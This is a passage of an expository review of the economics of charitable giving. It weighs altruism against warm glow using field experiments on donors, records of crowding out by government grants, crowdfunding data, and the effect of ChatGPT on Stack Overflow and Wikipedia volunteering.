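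Players with more friends in the village gave more and were less likely to switch from high to lower contributions, while household wealth did not reliably predict giving. Papamichalis and colleagues suggest starting cooperation with well-connected people. But the friendships were not randomly assigned, so whatever made some people popular may also have made them give more. Researchers could test the suggestion directly by persuading some well-connected villagers, chosen at random, to give more in the first rounds.

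Steady giving on the high path is consistent with both warm glow and conditional cooperation, because someone who gives for warm glow would continue whatever the others did, and a conditional cooperator would continue as long as the others gave. An estimate of warm glow from such a game also includes any steady giving that the model's other terms do not explain, which could come from habit, misunderstanding or concern for the neighbours' earnings. A better test would be to see what people on the high path do when the rest of their group stops giving. If the one-for-one estimate is right, most of them would soon give less.

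## Field experiments with donors and online contributors

Players in a laboratory game usually give away money that an experimenter has just handed them, and they know they are being studied. In a field experiment, researchers randomly vary a real appeal, and most of the people who receive it never learn that they took part. This gives a better picture of ordinary donors, though it rarely separates motives as cleanly as a laboratory can.

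### Pressure at the door

People who enjoy giving are glad to be asked, while those who give because they dislike refusing are not. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) used this difference to distinguish the two groups by warning some households that a collector was coming.

In one field experiment, collectors called on 7,668 households in towns around Chicago to ask for money for either a well-liked local children's hospital or a hazard research centre in North Carolina that few residents knew. According to AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, 3,166 households got no warning, and 3,432 found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, usually giving the hour of the visit. Another 1,070 got a flyer with a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

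The flyer should bring more people to the door if they enjoy giving, though those who have to be out could post a cheque, and it should help people stay away if they give under pressure. Without a flyer, 41 percent of households opened the door. The plain flyer cut that share by 9 percent and the flyer with the box by 23 percent. The plain flyer did not reduce giving, but the box reduced the share of households that gave by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the distant charity. Almost all the lost gifts were $10 or less. Only one household in the study gave by post or online.

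The fall in giving to the hospital appears only after adjusting for the collector, the date and the place. In the raw data, households with the box gave to the hospital slightly more often than the others did. The adjustment is reasonable because the three versions did not all run in the same weeks.

DellaVigna and colleagues then estimated how much people dislike refusing. In their model, giving the collector nothing causes a household discomfort equivalent to losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the distant charity. Each dollar given reduces the discomfort, which disappears at $10. The gift itself is worth q·ln(10.6 + g) to the household, where g is the gift and q measures how much the household likes giving to this charity. The table applies the hospital's figures to three households.

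| Liking for giving, q | Gift without pressure | Gift at the door | Household's gain or loss from the visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $0 | $2.20 | −$3.60 |
| 12 | $1.40 | $8.60 | −$2.00 |
| 25 | $14.40 | $14.40 | +$7.00 |

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that half of the donors liked the hospital and would have given something anyway, but would rather the collector had not come. They also estimate that about three quarters of all households had no wish to give to either charity. On average, a visit for the hospital left a household $1.10 worse off and raised 24 cents after costs.

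One household's gift is a tiny part of a hospital's budget, so a perfect altruist should value the fiftieth dollar given almost as much as the first. In the fitted model, however, the value of another dollar has halved by the time the gift reaches $10.60 (the 10.6 in the formula). DellaVigna and colleagues consider this more consistent with warm glow than with perfect altruism. This evidence is indirect because they did not vary what the hospital received from others. Donors might also feel that $10 was enough if they pictured it buying one small thing, such as a toy for the ward.

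Collectors can get gifts through pressure only while they can catch people unprepared, but such gifts are a small part of all giving. In a survey for the same study, people reported giving an average of $26 a year at the door and $115 by mail (counting at most $1,000 per person for each channel). In a summary published by Oxford University Press (2012), DellaVigna and colleagues expect similar results for telephone drives and charity banquets but think the study explains less about appeals by mail.

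### Telling people what others gave

Each semester, the University of Zurich asks its students to add small gifts to their tuition fees, 7 francs for a loan fund and 5 for a fund for foreign students. In *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, Frey and Meier (2004) had the university tell about 1,000 students that 64 percent of students had given in the past and another 1,000 that 46 percent had. Both figures were true, since one came from a recent semester and the other was a ten-year average.

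Of the students who saw the higher figure, 77 percent gave to at least one fund, compared with 74.7 percent of those who saw the lower one. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). The gap grew to 4.6 percentage points when Frey and Meier controlled for how often each student had given before (p of about 0.03, based on the test statistic). The effect came from students who had sometimes given in the past, while those who had always or never given hardly reacted.

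Neither perfect altruism nor pure warm glow predicts this rise. People may, for example, want to conform, care about fairness, or conclude that a popular fund must be a good one. A perfect altruist could also draw that conclusion, so the result doesn't rule out perfect altruism.

The experiment also allows a rough estimate of influence. An 18-point difference in the reported share changed giving by 4.6 points. If the university published the latest share every semester, one extra giver would lead to about a quarter of another giver the next semester, so r would be about 0.26. With the uncorrected gap of 2.3 points, r would be 0.13. The perfect altruist with a = 0.8 in the earlier example would be a borderline case, since they start to give at r = 0.25 when the cost is 1.

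Frey and Meier asked another group of students to guess how many others gave. Students who guessed 64 percent were 11.5 percentage points more likely to give than those who guessed 46 percent, a gap more than twice the experimental effect. The gap probably overstates the influence of others' giving, because generous people assume that others are generous too.

Meier (2006), in *Does framing matter for conditional cooperation?*, found that people gave more when others did even if the message reported how many had not contributed, but the relationship was weaker than when it reported how many had.

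In *A Field Experiment in Charitable Contribution*, Shang and Croson (2009) studied how much people give to an American public radio station once they have decided to give something. Volunteers answered calls from listeners who wanted to donate and, before asking for the amount, told some of them that another member had given $75, $180 or $300. The median gift the previous year was $75, and about 90 percent of donors had given less than $300. The $300 message raised the average gift the most, by $13, or 12 percent.

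Only new members responded significantly. They have less idea of what a suitable gift is, and the station suggested amounts from $50 to $2,500. Their larger gifts did not reduce what they gave the following year.

A replication at another station, *The Impact of Social Information on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2015), found no effect. Most of its donors were renewing members, the group that had not responded in the original study, so the two results are compatible. But the evidence for an effect on new members still comes largely from a single station.

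Renewing members do respond when the information relates to their own last gift. In *The impact of downward social information on contribution decisions*, Croson and Shang told members about another donor who had given more or less than the member had the year before, and members moved their gifts toward the other donor's. A fundraiser who announces an ordinary gift may therefore lead small donors to give more and large donors to give less.

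Donors seem to think more about their reputation than about their influence. Publishing donors' names increases gifts, either because people want prestige or because they hope that others will follow. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Public Recognition and Fundraising in the United States* describes experiments with 4,168 previous donors and 94 students designed to separate these two motives. The desire for a better social image explained most of the effect. Perfect altruists have the most to gain from being copied, so this suggests either that few of the donors are perfect altruists or that those who are don't expect to be copied.

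### Matching offers

Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested matching offers in letters from a liberal American civil liberties organisation to all 50,083 of its eligible past donors. A third received an ordinary letter. The rest were told that another member would add $1, $2 or $3 to every dollar they gave.

The table compares the results with how much three donors from the earlier examples value giving a dollar: a perfect altruist with a = 0.8, a warm-glow altruist with a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, and a pure warm-glow giver with b = 0.8. These values hold if the organisation is so large that one person's gift does not change the value of the next dollar.

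| Sponsor adds | Perfect altruist | Warm-glow altruist | Pure warm glow | Share who gave | Given per letter, without the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.8% | $0.81 |
| $1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.1% | $0.94 |
| $2 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 2.3% | $1.03 |
| $3 | 3.20 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 2.3% | $0.94 |

Offering a match increased the amount given per letter by 19 percent on average, but a match of $3 for each dollar donated raised no more than a match of $1. The higher rate doubles what a gift achieves, which should matter a great deal to a perfect altruist but not to someone who values only their own gift. The lack of response to the higher rate therefore suggests warm glow.

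The similar response to every match rate does not prove that donors gave purely for warm glow, partly because pure warm glow does not explain why the match offer brought in more gifts. A donor who cares only about their own dollars should not respond even to a $1 match. Karlan and List suggest that the sponsor's involvement may have vouched for the organisation or made the appeal seem urgent, and the letter did urge readers not to "lose this match". Another person's commitment may also have increased the warm glow from giving. Each of these effects would be the same at every match rate.

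Some altruists would also ignore the rate, for the same reason an altruist with logarithmic utility would ignore the multiplier in Mayo's experiment. Other donors may suspect that the sponsor will pay the full amount whatever they do. Karlan and List varied the sponsor's limit between $25,000 and $100,000, or left it unstated. With a match of $3 per dollar given, a total of $8,333 from other donors would exhaust the lowest limit, so a calculating altruist might have preferred a higher one. The limit made no clear difference to giving.

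The trial was also less precise than its size suggests, because only about one letter in fifty brought a gift. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference in giving between the $1 and $3 matches is about 23 cents per letter. Karlan and List calculate that giving rose by about 0.3 percent for each 1 percent fall in the price of providing a dollar to the organisation. At that rate, moving from the $1 to the $3 match would have added about 14 cents per letter, well within the margin. The results therefore rule out a strong response to the match rate but not a modest one.

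The offer raised giving by 55 percent in states that had voted for George W. Bush and had almost no effect in the others. Neither perfect altruism nor warm glow predicts this difference. Liberal donors in conservative states may feel isolated and respond more to learning that they have an ally, but the difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers divided the donors in several other ways too.

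The smaller match brings in more new giving per dollar the sponsor spends. If the sponsor pays in full, the $1 match costs 94 cents per letter and brings in 12 cents of new giving, an influence of 0.13. The $3 match costs $2.81 per letter and brings in the same 12 cents, an influence of 0.04.

Steffen Huck and Imran Rasul found a less favourable result for matching when they wrote to regular visitors of the Bavarian State Opera on behalf of a charitable project. Matching increased the total including the sponsor's money, but donors gave less of their own money than when the letter only announced that someone had already made a large gift. The project would have raised the most by announcing the large gift without matching donations. Perfect altruists should have given at least as much with the match as after the outright gift. The opera's supporters behaved more as if they took the large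 gift as a sign that the project was worthwhile or that generous gifts were expected, and used the match to reach a target at lower cost.

Matching may also reduce later giving. Karlan and List report that Stephan Meier offered to match gifts from students in Zurich, and that students who had received the offer later gave less than those who had not. Donors who get used to each dollar they give having the effect of two may be disappointed when their gifts are no longer matched.

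### Appeals to effectiveness and to warm glow

Evidence that a charity works well should have much the same effect on a perfect altruist as a match, since both mean that each dollar does more good. Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood tested this with fundraising letters from Freedom from Hunger, an American charity. All the letters told the story of one person the charity had helped, and some also described scientific research on the programme's impact. Overall, adding the research changed neither how many people gave nor how much they gave.

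The average may hide opposite reactions. Among recent donors, those who had made large gifts became more likely to give when they read about the research, while those who had made small gifts gave less. Karlan and Wood interpret the large donors as altruists and the small ones as warm-glow givers, for whom the research interrupted an emotional story. This is plausible, but the size of past gifts is weak evidence of motive, partly because it also depends on wealth.

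Amanda Chuan and Anya Samak tried instead to strengthen the warm glow. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Seeking the Why of Giving* describes their work with a Chicago charity that collected holiday donations to provide blankets for people in need. Their attempt did not raise giving. Donors may still have felt a warm glow, since the attempt may have failed to strengthen it. But the result suggests that knowing why people give does not tell charities how to get them to give more.

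### New money or moved money

A successful appeal may raise money that donors would otherwise have given to other causes or in later months. In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm examined this with records from British charity accounts, which people pay into and draw on to make donations. They followed gifts before and after six disaster appeals between 2009 and 2014, including those for the Haiti earthquake and the Syrian war. The study was not a randomised trial, so they compared the weeks around each appeal with ordinary weeks, adjusting for season, public holidays and similar factors.

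| Weeks after the appeal | Gifts to disaster charities, compared with usual | Gifts to all other charities, compared with usual |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | +381% | +11% |
| 5–9 | +54% | −6% |
| 10–14 | +12% | −4% |
| 15–19 | +4% | −3% |

Other charities received more than usual at first, then somewhat less. Over the whole 20 weeks, their income was 0.8 percent below normal, which is indistinguishable from no change. The appeals therefore seem to have increased total giving and brought forward some gifts to other causes, rather than permanently taking money from those causes.

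The estimate for other charities has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, which matters because they normally receive about 15 times as much from these accounts as the disaster charities do. By a rough calculation, a 4 percent loss, at the edge of that range, would cancel about half of the disaster charities' gain. The account holders are also unusually generous, with about half giving enough to rank in the top tenth of British donors. On the other hand, they cannot overdraw their accounts, which makes it harder for them to support a new cause without cutting back on others, so it is more impressive that they showed no clear net cut.

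After each appeal, gifts to the disaster charities fell back to the same level, even though some appeals had raised far more than others. People gave because the need had risen, as a perfect altruist would, and stopped when the emergency became less visible. It is unclear from the records whether they stopped because they thought the need had been met or because nobody was asking any more.

### What keeps regular donors giving

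Grunewald, Oslislo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Charitable Giving*, studied 127,611 donors who gave a fixed monthly sum to the German branch of an international children's charity between 2018 and 2023. The average donor gave €16.39 a month. The charity sent two kinds of letter, one asking donors to raise their monthly gift and the other asking for a single extra gift, usually for an emergency.

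The charity did not randomise its letters, but it sent them to different donors at different times for administrative reasons. Grunewald and colleagues compared donors who had just received a letter with similar donors who had not yet received one. A request to increase the monthly gift raised it by an average of 19 cents. This is a small amount per donor, but the average donor stays for seven and a half years, and the researchers estimated the gain from one yearly campaign at nearly €2 million.

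Three months after the request, the increase in monthly giving was 32 percent smaller among donors who had received an appeal for an extra gift one to four months before the request than among donors who had not. The gap was larger when the two letters were closer together.

This average combines two opposite responses. Compared with donors who had not received the earlier appeal, those who had answered it increased their monthly gifts by almost four times as much, and those who had ignored it by less than half as much. The discouraging effect on those who had ignored the appeal was gone after about three months, while the encouraging effect on those who had answered it was still there after three to four months.

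Grunewald and colleagues explain this with a warm glow that builds up. A donor has a stock of "virtue capital", A, a kind of accumulated moral satisfaction. Giving d adds to it, and some of it wears off each period:

next period's A = δA + d

where δ is the fraction that survives. The donor's utility in each period is

A + A·d − d²

The middle term makes giving more rewarding for someone who has given before, so in the notation used here, b grows with past giving. Refusing an appeal reduces the stock, which makes the person less willing to give afterward.

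The model fits the direction of the results better than their duration. It allows a steady monthly gift only if more than half of the stock disappears each period. If a period is a month, less than a sixteenth of the boost from an extra gift would remain after four months, yet donors who had made one were still responding much more strongly at that point. To match this, the formula would need longer periods or a different shape.

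A simpler explanation is that some people are more likely than others to answer any letter. Grunewald and colleagues reply that the two groups' monthly gifts followed the same path before the request. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because monthly gifts rarely change unless someone asks, so the paths would match even if the groups differed in how they respond to letters. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that donors who had ignored an appeal responded normally again after three months, which would not happen if the difference were a fixed trait. A temporary distraction, such as a busy spring, could still explain the pattern. The 32 percent loss is more reliable than the comparison between those who answered the first letter and those who did not, because it does not depend on who answered.

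If the loss is real, a charity that sends an emergency appeal should wait about three months before asking for a larger monthly gift. The study provides less evidence about why donors keep paying the basic €16. A standing payment continues until the donor stops it, so it may last because the donor still wants to give or because cancelling is a nuisance. These contributions are sustainable under repetition only in the first case.

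### Upvotes and awards for unpaid work online

Volunteers who answer questions or write encyclopedia articles contribute time instead of money, and a website can thank them at almost no cost. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) tested a minimal form of thanks on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. For four months in 2022, shortly before chatbots began to change how people use such sites, they gave one or two anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions. Users did not know the votes came from an experiment. The final sample had 22,856 users, each with one question.

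| Share of users who later... | No added upvote, after 4 weeks | Upvoted, after 4 weeks | Increase after 4 weeks | Increase after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | 6.3% | 1.1% (not significant) |
| answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 6.4% |

A second upvote had no detectable further effect. The effect on answers is more interesting, because a person whose own problem is solved gains little by solving a stranger's. Only that effect lasted, though it halved within three months.

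An upvote pleases the person who receives it, but it also moves their question up the site's rankings, and upvoted questions were about 9 percentage points more likely to get an answer. Wachs and colleagues estimate that this higher chance of an answer accounts for at most a fifth of the upvote's effect on asking but perhaps two thirds of its effect on answering. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 31 to 98 percent. On this reading, people help others mainly because they have received help, and less because of the compliment. They may be passing on a favour, or have come to feel part of a community, or have got into the habit of visiting the site.

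Upvotes had no detectable effect among the 4,292 users whose questions already had an answer when the experiment began. This is some evidence against the claim that the upvote itself explains most of the extra questions, because the compliment of an upvote should have pleased these users just as much as the others. But the test in this group could rule out only effects larger than 5 percentage points, and the effect in the full sample was about 2, so upvotes may have had an effect here that was too small to detect.

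Missing data are a bigger concern. About a third of the questions dropped out of the study, mostly because someone deleted them, and questions that received no added votes dropped out more often. Wachs and colleagues recalculated the results under the most pessimistic assumptions about who was missing. Both effects remained positive for users who received a single upvote. When they combined users who received one or two upvotes, the effect on posting anything at all was still positive, but each of the two separate effects could have been zero or negative.

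Awards that other people can see appear to have a larger effect. Jana Gallus gave purely symbolic awards to randomly chosen new editors of the German-language Wikipedia. Wachs and colleagues estimate that the awards increased the number who stayed active by roughly 20 percent, and Gallus found that the effect persisted over the following four quarters. The recipients mostly write under pseudonyms, so the awards were of little use in a career. In another Wikipedia experiment, by Michael Restivo and Arnout van de Rijt, awards from fellow editors raised recipients' productivity by 60 percent, and the effect lasted at least 90 days.

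A perfect altruist would have no reason to edit Wikipedia more after an award, unless the award showed that their earlier edits had been more useful than they thought. Warm glow in the broad sense, including prestige and a feeling of belonging, explains the response more easily. It also fits the timing, because newcomers have not yet settled whether they see themselves as Wikipedia editors, and one award at that point affected their editing for a year.

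## Records of real giving and volunteering

Records of ordinary giving cover far more people than any experiment and often span many years, but in most of them nobody varied anything at random, which makes crowding out hard to measure. For example, a flood may bring a charity both a government grant and more donations, so grants can seem to attract gifts even if each donor gives less than they would have without the grant.

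### Government grants and private gifts

Public radio is useful for studying crowding out because anyone in range can listen without paying. Kingma (1989), in *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-Out Effect, Income Effect, and Price Effect*, matched the gifts of American households with the revenue of public radio stations, including their government grants. Kingma found partial crowding out, and the estimate became a benchmark because nobody else had data that matched donors to stations. Manzoor and Straub (2005), in *The robustness of Kingma's crowd-out estimate*, applied the same method to very similar data from 1996 and did not reproduce the result. Kingma's original finding could also arise without any donor responding to a grant, if governments gave more to stations whose listeners gave little.

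Most other studies of this kind have found little crowding out. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2010) lists many of them, including a 1995 study of British charities by Jyoti Khanna, John Posnett and Todd Sandler. It describes the estimates as mostly small, often near zero and sometimes showing crowding in. Khanna and Sandler later found crowding in among British charities.

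De Wit and Bekkers (2017) combined the results of experiments and of studies based on records in *Government support and charitable donations*. About two thirds of the estimates showed crowding out and one third showed crowding in. An extra dollar from the government was associated with an average drop in donations of 64 cents in experiments, with a margin of error of 6 cents, and an average rise of 6 cents in the other studies.

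This gap could exist even if people in laboratories have the same motives as ordinary donors. Group size could account for some of it, as Ribar and Wilhelm argued. Participants in experiments also usually pay the tax themselves, whereas a grant to one charity costs each of its donors almost nothing.

Donors also have to know about a grant before they can respond to it. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking point out in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* that experimenters tell participants exactly what "the government" is giving, while real donors know very little about the public money that charities receive. Bernard and Gazel (2025) report in *In or out?* that none of the 50 non-experimental studies in the 2017 review explicitly states that donors could easily see what others had contributed. A perfect altruist who has never heard of a grant will not give less because of it, so an average effect near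 zero is weak evidence against perfect altruism.

The figure of 6 cents may also understate crowding out, because events such as floods can raise both grants and donations, and because the voters who elect governments are often the same people who give to charity. In 1998, Abigail Payne tried to correct for this using changes in government payments to individuals in each state, which affect grants but should not otherwise affect donations to a particular charity. Her estimate of crowding out rose from zero to around 50 percent.

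Causation can also run from private gifts to government funding. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking cite studies of American higher education in which private gifts led governments to cut their subsidies, so the state was easy riding on donors. A perfect altruist who gives to a university would need to subtract the lost subsidy from the gift's effect, while a graduate who gives for the warm glow would not.

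When grants do attract gifts, donors may be treating the grants as a sign of quality. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking report that Garth Heutel found a stronger positive link between grants and gifts among younger charities, which donors know less about. This fits the signalling explanation, though officials may also be good at picking young charities that were about to grow anyway.

Government spending might instead move donations from one cause to another. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking describe evidence that donors in countries with extensive welfare spending favour "expressive" causes. That would fit Chung's model, in which people who care about several causes turn to the ones the state neglects. But *Do Government Expenditures Shift Private Philanthropic Donations to Particular Fields of Welfare?* (De Wit, Neumayr and colleagues, 2018) found no association between government spending and how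 much people gave to each sector. Comparisons between countries are poor evidence either way, because countries with large welfare states differ from others in wealth, religion and tax law.

### When charities stop asking

Gifts may fall after a grant because the charity, rather than its donors, has changed its behaviour. Andreoni and Payne tried to separate the charities' response from the donors' using the tax returns of 8,062 American charities, mostly providers of social services, from 1985 to 2002. They estimated how grants affect donations, how grants affect spending on fundraising, and how much each dollar of fundraising brings in. Multiplying the last two estimates gives the donations a charity loses by cutting its fundraising, and the rest of the change in donations is the donors' own response.

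| Effect of an extra $1,000 in grants | Change |
|---|---|
| Spending on fundraising | −$137 |
| Donations lost because the charity asks less | −$772 |
| Donors' own response to the grant | +$45 |
| Total donations | −$727 |

A charity that receives a $1,000 grant gains $410, counting what it saves on fundraising. Crowding out is about 73 percent, close to laboratory estimates, but donors seem to cause none of it.

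Some events affect both grants and gifts, so Andreoni and Payne needed something that changes one without directly affecting the other. For grants, they used the seniority of a state's members of Congress, who may be able to steer federal money. For fundraising, they used each charity's debts and the cost of its premises, reasoning that a charity with higher bills will ask for more money, while donors rarely see the bills. Without these corrections, grants appeared to increase donations.

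Both substitutes have weaknesses. Seniority predicted grants only modestly and in a surprising direction, since charities received less when their state's Democratic members were more senior. Premises are a bigger problem for estimating how much of the fall in donations comes from charities and how much from donors. A charity may move into larger offices because its donations are rising, which would make fundraising look more productive than it is. Andreoni and Payne estimate that another dollar of fundraising brings in about $5.60. If the true figure were $3, the $137 cut in fundraising would reduce donations by only $411, and donors' own response would account for the other $316 of the fall.

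Charities may also underreport their fundraising spending, but this matters less. If every charity reports half of what it spends, the estimated return on each dollar is twice the real one and the estimated cut in spending is half the real one, so the errors cancel when the two estimates are multiplied.

The results also depend on which charities are in the sample. Leaving out those concerned with crime and the law reduces total crowding out to 55 percent, of which donors themselves account for about a fifth. Adding environmental charities raises the total to 126 percent, and adding youth organisations instead raises it to 124 percent. In both cases, a grant would leave the charity with less money than before. A few kinds of organisation, such as boys' and girls' clubs, produce these extreme figures. In nearly every version, though, reduced fundraising explains most of the crowding out. This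 explanation can't apply to charities that never report any fundraising, which Andreoni and Payne left out.

The large return on fundraising suggests that many gifts depend on a request, as the experiment with collectors in Chicago also found. A perfect altruist who knew what every charity needed and received would not have to be asked. But a fundraising letter can bring in money by informing altruists of a need, by offering a chance to feel generous or by making refusal uncomfortable. Charities' accounts record only the cost of the letter and the size of the gift, so they don't show which of these led people to give.

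The cause of the fall in donations matters for policy. If donors give less because they think the grant has met the need, a government can do little about it. If donations fall because charities have stopped asking, the government can make a grant conditional on the charity's total spending rising by the full amount of the grant. Andreoni and Payne's main estimate implies that a charity could meet this condition by continuing to ask for donations as before.

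It is less clear that a charity can win its donors back after the grant ends. Andreoni and Payne's earlier work suggests that charities raise more when government support falls. In Germany, however, researchers found that cuts in public funding started what De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking call a "starvation cycle", in which charities find it increasingly hard to obtain income. A charity that has let its fundraising staff go and lost touch with its supporters may be unable to replace the grant, even if those supporters are still willing to give.

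### Leaving the rest to later donors

Crowdfunding websites avoid one problem with grants, because everyone can see what others have given. On DonorsChoose, American schoolteachers ask the public to pay for classroom projects. Each page shows the amount needed, the amount raised so far and a deadline four months after the project was posted. If the project reaches its target, the website buys the materials. If it falls short, donors can take their money back or move it to another project.

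Suppose a $500 project has raised $400 and has three months left. A perfect altruist may reason that later visitors will probably provide the last $100, and so keep their money. With two days left, the same person has more reason to give. Tajali and Saboury (2025), in *Why give if others will?*, therefore predict that gifts that do not complete a project will be smaller when more money has already come in and larger when more time has passed.

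Tajali and Saboury tested these predictions with records of 14.7 million donations up to 2020. They estimate that a donor who finds a new $500 project already half funded gives about $13 less than one who finds it with no funding, holding the number of earlier donors constant. They also estimate that a donor who finds the project still without any funding after two months gives about $7 more than one who finds it that way on the first day.

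The effect of earlier gifts is the less convincing of the two. The main estimates leave out gifts that complete a project. When a project needs only $30 more, any gift of $30 or more completes it, so only gifts under $30 stay in the sample. The average gift in the sample would therefore shrink as projects filled up, even if donors ignored earlier gifts. The effect also turns slightly positive when Tajali and Saboury drop the first gift to each project, or drop projects with more than 40 gifts. They argue that attractive projects collect more money and receive larger gifts, which hides some of the crowding out. This may be true, but it also makes the size of the effect hard to trust.

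The effect of time is more reliable, because a deadline puts no upper limit on a gift, and the effect held up in both of these checks. But in Tajali and Saboury's main equation, it weakens as a project raises more money and disappears once about half of the goal is reached, whereas their theory predicts that it should hold at every level of funding. Giving could also rise near a deadline for other reasons. The website moves urgent projects up its list, which Tajali and Saboury could allow for only roughly, and donors may get more warm glow from rescuing a project at the last moment than from starting one.

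Tajali and Saboury conclude that perfect altruism is the main motive on the site. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that some donors wait for others. About 57 percent of the contributions came from organisations, whose motives may differ from those of individual donors. If donors do wait, a shorter deadline would give them less reason to, but it would also leave less time for new donors to find the project.

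On Ulule, a French crowdfunding site, people who contribute usually get something in return, such as a copy of the book they helped fund. Bernard and Gazel used records of 926,515 contributions to 16,498 projects to ask whether these rewards change how people respond to one another's contributions. They expected more crowding in when a project mainly benefits those who pay, and more crowding out when everyone can enjoy the result.

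The results mostly followed this pattern. When twice as much had already been raised, contributions were about 4 percent larger for the most local projects, such as concerts only people nearby could attend, and about 0.6 percent smaller for the most widely supported ones. Publishing and journalism was the only category with crowding out, and journalism projects accounted for most of it. Bernard and Gazel suggest that freely available goods attract altruists, who give less when others give, while projects with private rewards attract people who mainly want the reward.

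Attractive projects raise more money and may also draw larger contributions, which would look like crowding in. Bernard and Gazel measure how local a project is by the distance to its farthest supporter, which tends to grow with the number of supporters. The "very global" projects had 112 contributions on average and the "very local" ones 19, so part of the contrast may be between popular and unpopular projects.

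The private benefits of volunteering seem to work similarly. Bernard and Gazel cite a study of American parks by Matthew Kotchen and Katherine Wagner, in which contributions from others attracted more volunteering at environmental parks than at other parks. Volunteers at environmental parks can enjoy the trails while they work. More generally, IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* finds little evidence that public spending reduces gifts of time or money.

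### Chinese Wikipedia loses its audience

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked access to Chinese-language Wikipedia from the mainland. Volunteers in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit it, but they had lost many of their readers and fellow editors. Michael Zhang and Feng Zhu found in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (2011) that these volunteers contributed less after the block. This is stronger evidence than most records can provide, because the volunteers did not cause the change.

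The usual theory of perfect altruism predicts the opposite, that volunteers give more when others are blocked from contributing. Suppose two volunteers have 100 free hours each and utility ln x + ln G, where x is the time they keep and G is the total time given to the encyclopedia. Each gives about 33 hours. If the government blocks one of them, the other can no longer rely on that person's hours and should give 50. A volunteer motivated only by enjoyment of editing, regardless of what others do, would give the same hours as before.

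Zhang and Zhu's explanation is that volunteers get social benefits from contributing, and that these grow with the size of the group. In the notation used here, the weight on one's own gift, b, rises with group size. With utility ln x + b ln g, a volunteer with 100 hours gives 50 when b is 1. If half the group disappears and b falls to 0.5, the volunteer gives 33. Zhang and Zhu also found that the volunteers who valued social benefits most cut back most, as this explanation predicts.

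But a perfect altruist may also care how many people read an article, and the block removed readers as well as editors. If the remaining volunteer in the first example puts half as much weight on the total because it now serves half as many people, they give 33 hours, as before. If the encyclopedia lost a larger share of its readers than of its editors, the volunteer would give less. The fall in contributions is therefore stronger evidence against the simple model, in which the number of readers does not matter, than against perfect altruism in general.

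Editors also correct and extend one another's work, so an hour of editing may achieve less when there are fewer other editors. The difference between more and less sociable volunteers is the best evidence for the audience explanation, because losing readers would matter to any perfect altruist, sociable or not. It is weaker evidence against the collaboration explanation, since sociable editors probably also collaborate more.

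If the audience does matter, volunteers may keep working on a large project only while it stays large, because each one who leaves makes the work slightly less rewarding for the others.

### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, programmers could get quick answers without asking other people on Stack Overflow. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared the site with similar ones in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available. They found that activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 percent after six months, relative to the other sites (reported in Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*).

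This comparison assumes that without ChatGPT all the sites would have followed similar paths. That is a strong assumption, because during this period Russia was at war and China ended its strict pandemic controls. Some Russian and Chinese programmers probably used ChatGPT unofficially, in which case its true effect was larger than 25 percent.

Activity on the site can fall without a fall in giving, because people who ask questions mostly want help and may leave without becoming less generous. For the volunteers who write answers, ChatGPT changed several things at once, and their expected response depends on their motives.

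| What ChatGPT changes | Perfect altruist | Warm glow from the act alone | Warm glow that needs an audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| It meets part of the need for answers | Answers less | No change | No change |
| It draws readers away | Answers less, if the number helped matters | No change | Answers less |
| It makes answers quicker to write | Answers more | Answers more, unless the glow comes from the effort | Answers more |

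For a perfect altruist, ChatGPT is like an outside donor who supplies most of the public good. Volunteers of every type may also answer fewer questions just because fewer people are asking.

Records from Wikipedia show why it is hard to separate perfect altruism from other motives for contributing. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which readership and editing both declined more for articles whose content overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers. Perfect altruists would edit these articles less because people could now get the same information elsewhere, but editors who wanted an audience would also edit them less because fewer people were reading.

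Kim and colleagues studied Stack Overflow users who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release, comparing those who had mostly asked questions with those who had mostly answered them. After the release, average weekly answers per user rose by about 0.18 among the askers and fell by about 0.22 among the answerers. The askers' answers also became more similar to ChatGPT's, though the site banned AI-generated answers within a week of the release.

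The rise among askers sounds like a wave of new volunteers, but few of them had just started to answer.

| Askers who... | Number |
|---|---|
| answered both before and after ChatGPT's release | 2,802 |
| answered only before | 4,506 |
| answered only after | 611 |
| never answered | 3,405 |

The number of askers who answered anything fell by more than half, from 7,308 to 3,413. The average rose partly because those who stopped had been answering less than those who continued.

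The way Kim and colleagues sorted users may explain some of the rest. They grouped users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT appeared. Someone who happens to ask a lot and answer little one year will often be less one-sided the next, and someone who answers unusually often one year will often slow down. These ordinary changes would look like effects of ChatGPT. Kim and colleagues also tried other cut-offs for the groups, but that does not remove this problem.

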